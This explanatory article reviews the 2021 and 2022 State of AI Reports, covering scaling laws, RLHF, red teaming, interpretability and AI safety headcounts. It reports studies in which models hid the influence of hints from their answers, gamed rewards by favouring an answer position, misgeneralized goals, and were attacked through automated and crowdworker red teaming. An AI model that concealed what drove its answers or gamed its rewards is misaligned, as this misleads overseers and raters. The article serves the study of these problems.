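# The State of AI Report in 2021 and 2022: Language-Model Growth, Safety Research and Early Regulation

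## The State of AI Report and its account of growing language models

The *State of AI Report* is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence. The technology investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth wrote the 2021 and 2022 editions. Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and by 2021 had invested in more than 100 start-ups. Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in machine learning, assisted with both editions, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, joined for the second. The 2021 edition came out on 12 October and the 2022 edition on 11 October, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

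The authors describe each deck as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen". According to *AI's Year in Review*, they went through research papers, industry surveys, financial reports and funding news. Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter July 2022* (2022) also invited readers with a strong use case or a forthcoming paper to ask about submitting a slide. Fourteen outside reviewers read the 2021 edition and six read the 2022 edition. Each deck is an informed selection rather than a systematic survey. AI safety, which the 2022 edition defines as work on catastrophic risks from future AI, was part of the "Politics" section in 2021 and had its own section in 2022.

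Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which the authors grade a year later. They graded four of the eight forecasts from 2021 as right, and five of the nine from 2022, with one more partly right. The State of AI Report's predictions page lists 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were graded right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The success rate is 48% if only fully right forecasts count, or 57% if partly right ones count as half.

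A large language model is a neural network that has billions of parameters and is trained to predict text. Parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers measure the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, its data and its compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions.

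### Bigger models in more countries

In 2021 Hogarth and Benaich wrote that language models were in a "scale-out phase". It began with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had published in 2020. Others were now building their own, and the report called the models "nationalised" because each country wanted one. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had built Wudao, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The Korean company Naver had announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters, for Korean text. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, had announced a model for five European languages without disclosing all its details.

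The State of AI Report lists parameter counts and languages for these models, not test results, so it is mostly evidence of their developers' ambition. The authors also graded their own forecast of the first model with 10 trillion parameters generously. They marked it correct because Microsoft had shown that it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters, but added that nobody knew whether such models would learn any better than existing ones.

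The test results in the 2021 edition are uneven. Systems from Baidu, Google and Microsoft had all passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Human judges who tried to tell GPT-3's writing from a person's were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. But on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems written in ordinary language, GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored between 3% and 7%. The models ranged from 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters, so a more than thousandfold difference in size changed the score by a few percentage points at most. A computer science doctoral student with no special interest in mathematics scored 40%.

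On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about health, law, conspiracies and similar subjects, the best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for humans, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Hogarth and Benaich titled the slide "Big fat liars", which overstates the evidence. As they note, the benchmark's designers wrote questions to fool the largest GPT-3, and the models did fairly well on ordinary trivia. The results show that scale alone did not stop models from repeating common falsehoods, but they don't establish that larger models were less truthful in general.

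Within the year, OpenAI offered one remedy with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a search engine and give references for its answers. OpenAI recorded people doing the same task, turned their actions into text and trained the model to imitate them. Benaich and Hogarth reported that training on more of these demonstrations made the answers markedly more truthful and informative, and took WebGPT as an early sign that models would learn to use software tools.

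### The compute behind the growth

The 2022 edition places this growth in a longer history, using a study that divides machine learning into three eras. Before 2010, the training compute of notable models doubled every 20 months, or grew about 1.5 times a year. From 2010 to 2015, it doubled every six months, or quadrupled each year. The third era, from 2016, began with a jump of 100 to 1,000 times, after which compute doubled every ten months, or grew about 2.3 times a year. Benaich and Hogarth present this as an "incredible acceleration", which is accurate for the whole period, although by the same figures compute grew more slowly after the jump than from 2010 to 2015.

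Few institutions could pay for large-scale experiments. Benaich and Hogarth reported that the compute these experiments needed had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, while the share run by academics had fallen from about 60% to almost none. They called the gap between academia and industry "potentially beyond repair" and listed AI safety among the fields that would suffer, since fewer people could study the largest models directly.

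The figure covers only the largest experiments, and universities can drop out of that group while doing as much research as before. The 2021 edition ranked the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public research body, first in the world by volume of high-quality AI papers. The 2022 edition names one exception among the largest experiments, the 130-billion-parameter GLM-130B from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The 2021 evidence on academic budgets was even weaker, since it came from a Google researcher's poll on Twitter. The web summary of that edition, Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2021* (2021), treats the answers as a sign of the problem, not as a representative census.

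### Chinchilla: more text, smaller models

The main technical revision in the 2022 edition concerns how developers should use their compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, examines how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that most of it should go into size. Under their rule, ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times larger and a training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers followed this approach and trained most of the largest models after GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

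Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time, and noted which one reached the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, and its lowest point marks the best size for that budget.
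- They fitted a formula to all the final losses.

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a limited amount of text. The best N grows as some power of compute, and the three methods put that power at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. A power of one half means that parameters and tokens should grow in step. Ten times the compute then pays for a model about 3.2 times larger, with about 3.2 times as much text.

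Much of the disagreement with the OpenAI result came from how training was scheduled. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so a model they assessed partway through had not yet received its fine adjustments and looked worse than it would have on a schedule of the right length. This made training on small amounts of data look less effective than it was, and biased the estimate towards larger models.

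DeepMind then tested the prediction with a new model, Chinchilla, against its own earlier model Gopher. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The rule is approximate (Hoffmann and colleagues give Gopher's budget as 5.76 × 10²³), so the two budgets are about the same. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and Chinchilla on 20. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens, which by the same rule had used nearly 50% more compute. Chinchilla was cheaper to run than Gopher because it was smaller, but it was no cheaper to train, so it did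 little for universities that could not afford the training.

Benaich and Hogarth summarise the finding correctly but misprint Gopher's size as 230 billion parameters. That figure would make Chinchilla 3.3 times smaller than Gopher, but they describe it on the same slide as four times smaller. Their timeline of language models has larger errors, which can be seen by comparing it with the sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues list.

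| Model | Size on the 2022 timeline | Size in Hoffmann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 204 billion | 178 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 137 billion | 530 billion |
| LaMDA | 280 billion | 137 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion |

Each wrong number is the size of another model on the timeline (204 billion is HyperCLOVA's, for example), so these look like copying errors. They do change the timeline's account of growth, though. Megatron-Turing NLG came within 2% of the size of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM in 2021, and growth in the largest conventional models had nearly stopped by the time Chinchilla appeared. The timeline instead shows no model above 280 billion parameters until PaLM in 2022.

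### How the scaling law has held up

The most thorough check of the Chinchilla paper found a mistake but supported its conclusion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, all at the research group Epoch AI, tried to repeat the paper's third method. They did not have DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered data on 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts. The original formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model trained with Chinchilla's compute, while the other two methods implied 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The published margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

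One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed the main cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors when it should have summed them, and this made it stop too early. Rounding in the published numbers made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Putting the two DeepMind models into it shows where Gopher went wrong. Gopher's penalty for limited size comes to about 0.05 and its penalty for limited text to about 0.13. For Chinchilla the two are 0.08 and 0.08. Gopher had spent heavily to shrink a penalty that was already small. A later check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), recovered 115 points from a different chart in the paper and again put the exponent at about 0.50.

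The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is less universal than the principle of growing the model and its training data together. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data lowered the best ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may therefore prefer a smaller model trained on far more text than the ratio suggests, and many developers have since taken this approach.

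Benaich and Hogarth forecast from Chinchilla that within a year a leading model would train on ten times as much data, "proving data-set scaling vs. parameter scaling". Benaich (2023), in *State of AI Report*, graded this as right because OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens. That grade is too generous, since OpenAI had not confirmed the number, as Benaich acknowledged. Even if correct, it is 9.3 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, short of the forecast tenfold increase, and the predictions page's definition of a partial includes a threshold "approached but not crossed". Meta's Llama 2, whose data size was public, had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

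The second half of the forecast looks less accurate. According to the same rumours, GPT-4 had eight sets of weights with 220 billion parameters each, far more than Chinchilla had. If they were true, both data and parameters had grown, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than increasing data alone.

The authors graded another forecast leniently too. In 2021 they had forecast that a small image-recognition model would match the best one with a tenth of its parameters. They marked this right for a Google model that had about a fifth of the parameters and scored slightly lower, 89.53% against 90.88%. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found the grading in the 2025 edition harsh, but the grading of these earlier forecasts was not.

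The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that doubling both parameters and tokens removes a little over a fifth of what remains of the two penalties, so each doubling gains less than the one before. But the formula's constants apply to one way of building and training a model, and a better method can change them.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Developers cannot tell from a falling loss what a model will be able to do. Benaich and Hogarth took up this problem in their next slide, on emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the idea, calls abilities emergent if they are absent in small models but present in larger ones, and so could not have been predicted by extrapolating the small models' results. Arithmetic is one example. According to the paper, the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and a model trained on better data may acquire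 it with less compute or fewer parameters. Benaich and Hogarth thought that tasks beyond the models of 2022 might soon come within reach, but that harmful abilities might arrive just as unexpectedly, which would make it harder to judge a model's safety in advance.

They also raised the objection, which others later developed, that the jump may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it solves 11% of problems, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

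Researchers at Stanford found evidence for this in 2023. Benaich reported that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. When the researchers switched to measures that give partial credit, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. Benaich noted that not everyone was convinced, and the practical worry partly remains. Someone who wants working code or a correct dose needs the whole answer to be right, so for that person the jump is real. Testers who track partial scores may get earlier warning of it.

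Mathematics was the clearest case of a skill that improved faster than forecasters predicted. In 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, 43.4 points above the previous record. Forecasters had expected the year's best score to be 13%. Google built Minerva by training PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It had the model write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. The 2021 edition was right that size alone was doing little for mathematics, but this was a poor guide to the next year's progress because developers changed several other things at once.

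Benaich and Hogarth cautioned that automatic marking could check only Minerva's final answers, and that some correct answers may have rested on faulty reasoning. They compared Minerva with an OpenAI system that wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That system had solved only two problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which requires full proofs. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score, with proofs written in ordinary language.

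## The alignment research the reports described

AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In their 2021 report, Benaich and Hogarth introduced some alignment researchers but explained almost none of their methods. They saw "cause for some optimism" in four new efforts. Paul Christiano, who used to run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, had created the Alignment Research Center. Buck Shlegeris had started Redwood Research, a ten-person organisation for applied alignment work. David Krueger had joined the University of Cambridge to work on alignment. The organisation Ought was studying how to delegate open-ended thinking to advanced AI systems.

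A year later, Benaich and Hogarth devoted six slides to methods and experiments and a seventh to a new company. The slides are short, and several of the original papers contain results that weaken the slides' claims.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The likeliest continuation of a prompt is not always a helpful answer. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

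1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that the contractors had written. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. No person rated answers at this step.

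The reward model learns from pairs of answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the answer that the contractor preferred and r_l is the score of the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the gap between them into a probability. If one answer scores 1.1 more than another, the reward model predicts that a person would prefer it about 75% of the time, or at odds of three to one. The loss is 0.29 if the contractor did prefer it and 1.39 if the contractor chose the other answer, so training corrects the scores much more strongly in the second case.

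The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. A language model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well but that people would not like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step. For a prompt x and an answer y, the language model tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer three times as likely as before, the penalty is β × log 3, or about 1.1β. With β at 1, that would cancel the whole reward gap in the example above. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

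OpenAI tested the result on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

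Other results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to use respectful language, but no less without that instruction, and much more when prompted to be toxic. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. Benaich and Hogarth describe RLHF as a way to align models "with human values", but Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

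Benaich and Hogarth wrote on the slide that the training took less than 2% of GPT-3's original compute and 20,000 hours of human feedback, and OpenAI's publications support both figures. Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. The first step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, which together are 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. That total leaves out the reward model and any trial runs. The 20,000 hours appear in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), and would average 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, for each of the 40 contractors.

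Benaich and Hogarth also reported that OpenAI saw RLHF as a core building block for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at all economically valuable work. They left out the first half of OpenAI's sentence, which said that it did not expect RLHF to be enough. RLHF depends on people judging a model's answers accurately. People become less able to do this as tasks get harder, and a model may learn to tell its raters what they want to hear. OpenAI proposed training models to help the raters. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when they were also shown the model's own critiques of those summaries.

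Recent evidence suggests that raters can miss what influenced an answer even when the task is simple. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) cites a test that added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, so a rater who saw only the answer would not have known about the hint's influence. The model acknowledged the hint in its answer but not in its reasoning in only 0.5% of cases.

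### Feedback in words

A ranking shows which answer a person preferred but not why. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried to use the reasons as well. They took 100 Reddit posts, had InstructGPT summarise each one, and wrote comments on how to improve the summaries. InstructGPT then produced 20 revisions of each summary. A program picked the revision whose meaning was closest to the comment, and the team trained GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

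Human judges then compared summaries of 100 new posts with the ones that the Reddit users had written themselves.

| Summaries written by | Preferred to the Reddit users' own |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's first drafts | 44% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revised drafts | 51% |

Benaich and Hogarth reported that 100 samples of feedback had brought GPT-3 to human level. The 51% figure is correct, but most of the improvement came from training on InstructGPT's unrevised drafts, which raised GPT-3 from 19% to 44% without the written feedback. InstructGPT's own ability came from tens of thousands of prompts and a large amount of human rating. Judges preferred the model trained on revised drafts to the one trained on unrevised drafts 57% of the time, with a standard error of five points, so chance could explain much of that difference. "Human level"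 here means the level of people summarising their own Reddit posts, not of professional editors.

The same slide gives another example of an ability that emerges with scale. Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters succeeded less than 9% of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.5% of the time. But the scoring was again all-or-nothing, since an answer had to match the target sentence exactly. The team also tested no model between these two sizes.

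The experiment provides stronger evidence that written comments can guide revisions than that they can replace rankings. The chosen revisions included at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions made without seeing the comment. In their web summary of *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) asked how much information developers lose when they reduce detailed criticism to a preference or a score. That is a good question about RLHF, but an experiment with 100 Reddit posts can't answer it conclusively.

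### Attacking models to find their faults

In red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults before users encounter them. People are slow at this and tend to think of similar attacks. The DeepMind paper *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated part of this work. One language model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot based on Gopher answered them, and a third model flagged offensive answers. It flagged answers to 3.7% of the questions, which gave DeepMind more than 18,000 failures to study.

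When Perez and colleagues trained the questioning model to provoke more failures, it succeeded over 40% of the time, but mostly with variations on one question. A high success rate can therefore come from a single weakness. The method also counts only the harms that the flagging model detects. Benaich and Hogarth suggested that a future classifier might look for power-seeking or malicious code, which would be harder to detect than an insult.

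They also reported that Anthropic's RLHF models became harder to attack and less harmful as they grew. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The study covered plain models, models prompted to behave well, models that picked the least harmful of 16 possible answers, and RLHF models. Only the RLHF models improved with size, so the slide correctly limits the claim to them.

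But the improvement appears only in an automatic harmlessness score, one of the two main measures. The other measure, the crowdworkers' ratings of how well their attacks had succeeded after each conversation, shows no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The RLHF models had been trained to maximise a score similar to the automatic one, so larger models may simply have been better at getting high scores. The crowdworkers' ratings are also uncertain, because reviewers who read the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. In their own informal testing, Ganguli and colleagues found attacks that the crowdworkers had not tried, so a model that did well in the experiment could still have had serious faults.

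### Looking inside the network

RLHF and red teaming deal only with a model's behaviour, while mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the network produces that behaviour by turning its calculations into steps a person can follow. Benaich and Hogarth's example was an Anthropic study. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier text.

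An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and, a page later, "Marta" again. An attention head in an earlier layer marks "Kowalski" as the word that followed "Marta". The induction head, in a later layer, uses that mark to locate "Kowalski" and raises the probability that the model predicts it next. This works for any two words, even if they never appeared together in training.

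Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or looser versions of them, perform most of a model's in-context learning, which is its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Networks with one layer cannot form these heads and did not show this jump. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could form them, the jump appeared there too. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and Benaich and Hogarth rightly presented the idea as a hypothesis.

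Later work supports the hypothesis for one meaning of in-context learning and contradicts it for another. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage. On Anthropic's measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smaller models.

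*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three more models. The task also matters. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced two small models to guessing on artificial sequences, which mostly require copying patterns. Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

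Three years after the Anthropic study, researchers were still revising the explanation of one of the simplest known mechanisms, in models far smaller than the leading ones. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

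### The right skills and the wrong goal

A system can also learn to do a task well while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Krueger co-wrote, demonstrates this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

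The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first over the second. Benaich and Hogarth described this accurately but did not mention how much the failure depends on the training levels. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), from DeepMind, repeats the experiment and finds that varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to find it anywhere.

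That remedy is easy for someone who already knows which two goals the agent might confuse, but researchers have looked for others. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin by training on the new levels without receiving any rewards from them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a method that concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, so levels that separate the two goals can have more influence even if they are rare. The paper also shows how to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests, and the test levels have at most three chests within reach. A mouse carrying more than three keys is skilled enough but is pursuing keys for their own sake.

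Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always option A. They rewarded only correct answers, but the models learned to favour the position. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places CoinRun alongside emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow subject makes it misbehave much more widely. The two problems differ somewhat, because the CoinRun agent had a sound reward but too little variety in its training, while the training data in many emergent misalignment experiments, such as harmful advice, are bad in themselves.

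Benaich and Hogarth also described Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text-based adventure games that can reward players for theft or murder. Its designers labelled every possible action by how moral it is, so researchers can measure an agent's behaviour separately from its success. They also tested CMPS, which uses a language model with some moral knowledge to influence the agent's choices. Benaich and Hogarth wrote that it "greatly reduces immoral behavior" but gave no figure. The language model's moral judgement limits how well CMPS can work, much as the reward model limits RLHF.

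### Conjecture

The last safety slide in the 2022 report is about Conjecture, a London company that Benaich and Hogarth called the first well-funded start-up devoted purely to alignment. Its head, Connor Leahy, had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models. Conjecture assumed that someone would develop AGI within five years and that, on current trends, it would be catastrophic for humanity. It therefore favoured conceptual research and "uncorrelated bets", ideas that other laboratories were not trying. It was the first alignment group to publish its policy for handling findings that might be dangerous to share.

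The word "purely" distinguishes Conjecture from Anthropic, which already called itself a safety company and had raised $124 million by 2021, but also built large models. Benaich and Hogarth say only that Conjecture had raised "millions" from investors including the founders of GitHub, Stripe and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt a month after the 2022 report. In 2023 Conjecture turned to what it called cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. Its five-year forecast runs until late 2027.

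### Safety research or capabilities research?

RLHF is the hardest of these methods to classify, because there is a good case for calling it capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. It made a model more useful to OpenAI's customers than one with over 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for those customers, more alignment work was a better investment than larger models. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommends their paper even to "purely capabilities focused folks". InstructGPT also became better at following harmful instructions, because OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they rated answers for training.

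The same results can be used to argue that it is safety research, since a model that does what its user intends and invents fewer facts is better aligned in the ordinary sense of the word. Ouyang and colleagues argued that companies will avoid safety methods that make their products worse, so they are more likely to adopt a method that customers like. They also thought researchers would learn more from correcting real systems than from theorising about future ones.

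The two sides disagree mainly about whether RLHF will lead to methods that still work when people can no longer check a model's answers. No InstructGPT experiment measured a catastrophic risk, so RLHF counts as safety research under the 2022 edition's definition only if it leads to such methods. OpenAI hoped it would, but warned that aligning AGI would probably involve "very different problems" from aligning the models of 2022. Until the question is settled, any count of safety researchers depends partly on whether it includes people who work on RLHF.

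## How many people worked on AI safety, and how the reports counted them

In both editions Benaich and Hogarth argued that the world was neglecting AI safety. They reasoned that very few people worked on it, even though AI might transform society within a few decades and most researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority. They also assumed, without saying so, that more people would help, but a field can be small because nobody knows what extra staff should do.

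### When transformative AI might arrive

The date in the 2021 edition came from Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She defined transformative AI as AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. Her core assumption was that a trained network using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. She estimated how the chance of someone training such a network would rise each year as computing became cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Benaich and Hogarth reported her median as 2052, the year by which she saw a 50% chance that some organisation would be willing and able to train one.

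Nobody knows how much computation a transformative model needs, but an error in the estimate matters less than it might seem. If the true requirement were ten times higher than estimated, developers would need 3.3 more doublings of training compute. That would take less than three years at the ten-month doubling time reported in the 2022 edition, or nearly seven years if compute doubled every two years. The assumption that enough computation would produce transformative AI at all is harder to test.

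Forecasts have since moved much earlier. Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040 in August 2022. In October 2026 Benaich made "AGI 2027" the last of his nine forecasts for the following year, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of that edition. Only about half of the report's past forecasts came true. The two dates are not quite comparable, since AGI is a level of ability and transformative AI is an effect on the world, which could come later, but a gap of 25 years is too large for definitions to explain.

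### What researchers said about priorities

The 2021 edition cited a survey in which a team from Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania questioned 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The team found that 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, compared with 49% in a 2016 survey. Benaich and Hogarth called this "an overwhelming majority", which overstates a share of about two thirds.

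Zero To Mastery's *Machine Learning Monthly Newsletter October 2021* (2021) objected that the question was loaded, since hardly anyone would say that safety should have *less* priority. That is a fair criticism of the 68% taken alone. But respondents could also say that the current priority was about right, and in 2016 about half did not ask for more, so the increase since then is better evidence than the 68% itself.

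The definition of AI safety causes a bigger problem. The survey team defined it broadly, as the effort to keep the use of AI from harming humanity. Respondents who asked for more safety work could easily have been thinking of biased hiring software or unsafe self-driving cars. Benaich and Hogarth compared this broad demand with a count of people working in the much narrower field of long-term alignment research. A researcher could have wanted more safety work and still thought that the world had enough alignment researchers.

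The 69% in the 2022 edition came from a survey that year by the research group AI Impacts, which drew 738 responses from machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it already did, and defined such research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Benaich and Hogarth took the result as a sign that researchers "increasingly believe" safety to be a serious concern. The share had risen since 2016 but had not detectably changed from the 68% in the previous edition. That earlier figure came from 524 respondents, so chance alone could move it by about four points in either direction.

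They also cited a survey of researchers who work on language. Over 70% expected AI to bring social change on the scale of the industrial revolution this century, and nearly 40% thought it could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. According to a note on the slide, these percentages include only people who took a side. If a fifth of respondents had taken no side, 40% of the rest would be 32% of everyone.

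### The 2021 count: under 50 or under 100?

The 2021 edition contains two headcounts. In the summary, Hogarth and Benaich wrote that fewer than 50 researchers worked full-time on AI safety at the major AI labs. On a later slide, they wrote that fewer than 100 researchers worked on AI alignment at seven leading organisations. The State of AI team collected these numbers itself. According to a footnote, the numbers cover only long-term alignment, not safety work on nearer-term problems, and the chart includes both industry and academic groups.

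The summary's wording is therefore wrong in one respect, because it seems to use "safety" to mean only alignment. Safety is a broader category, so a true count of safety researchers at the labs would have been higher than the count of alignment researchers there.

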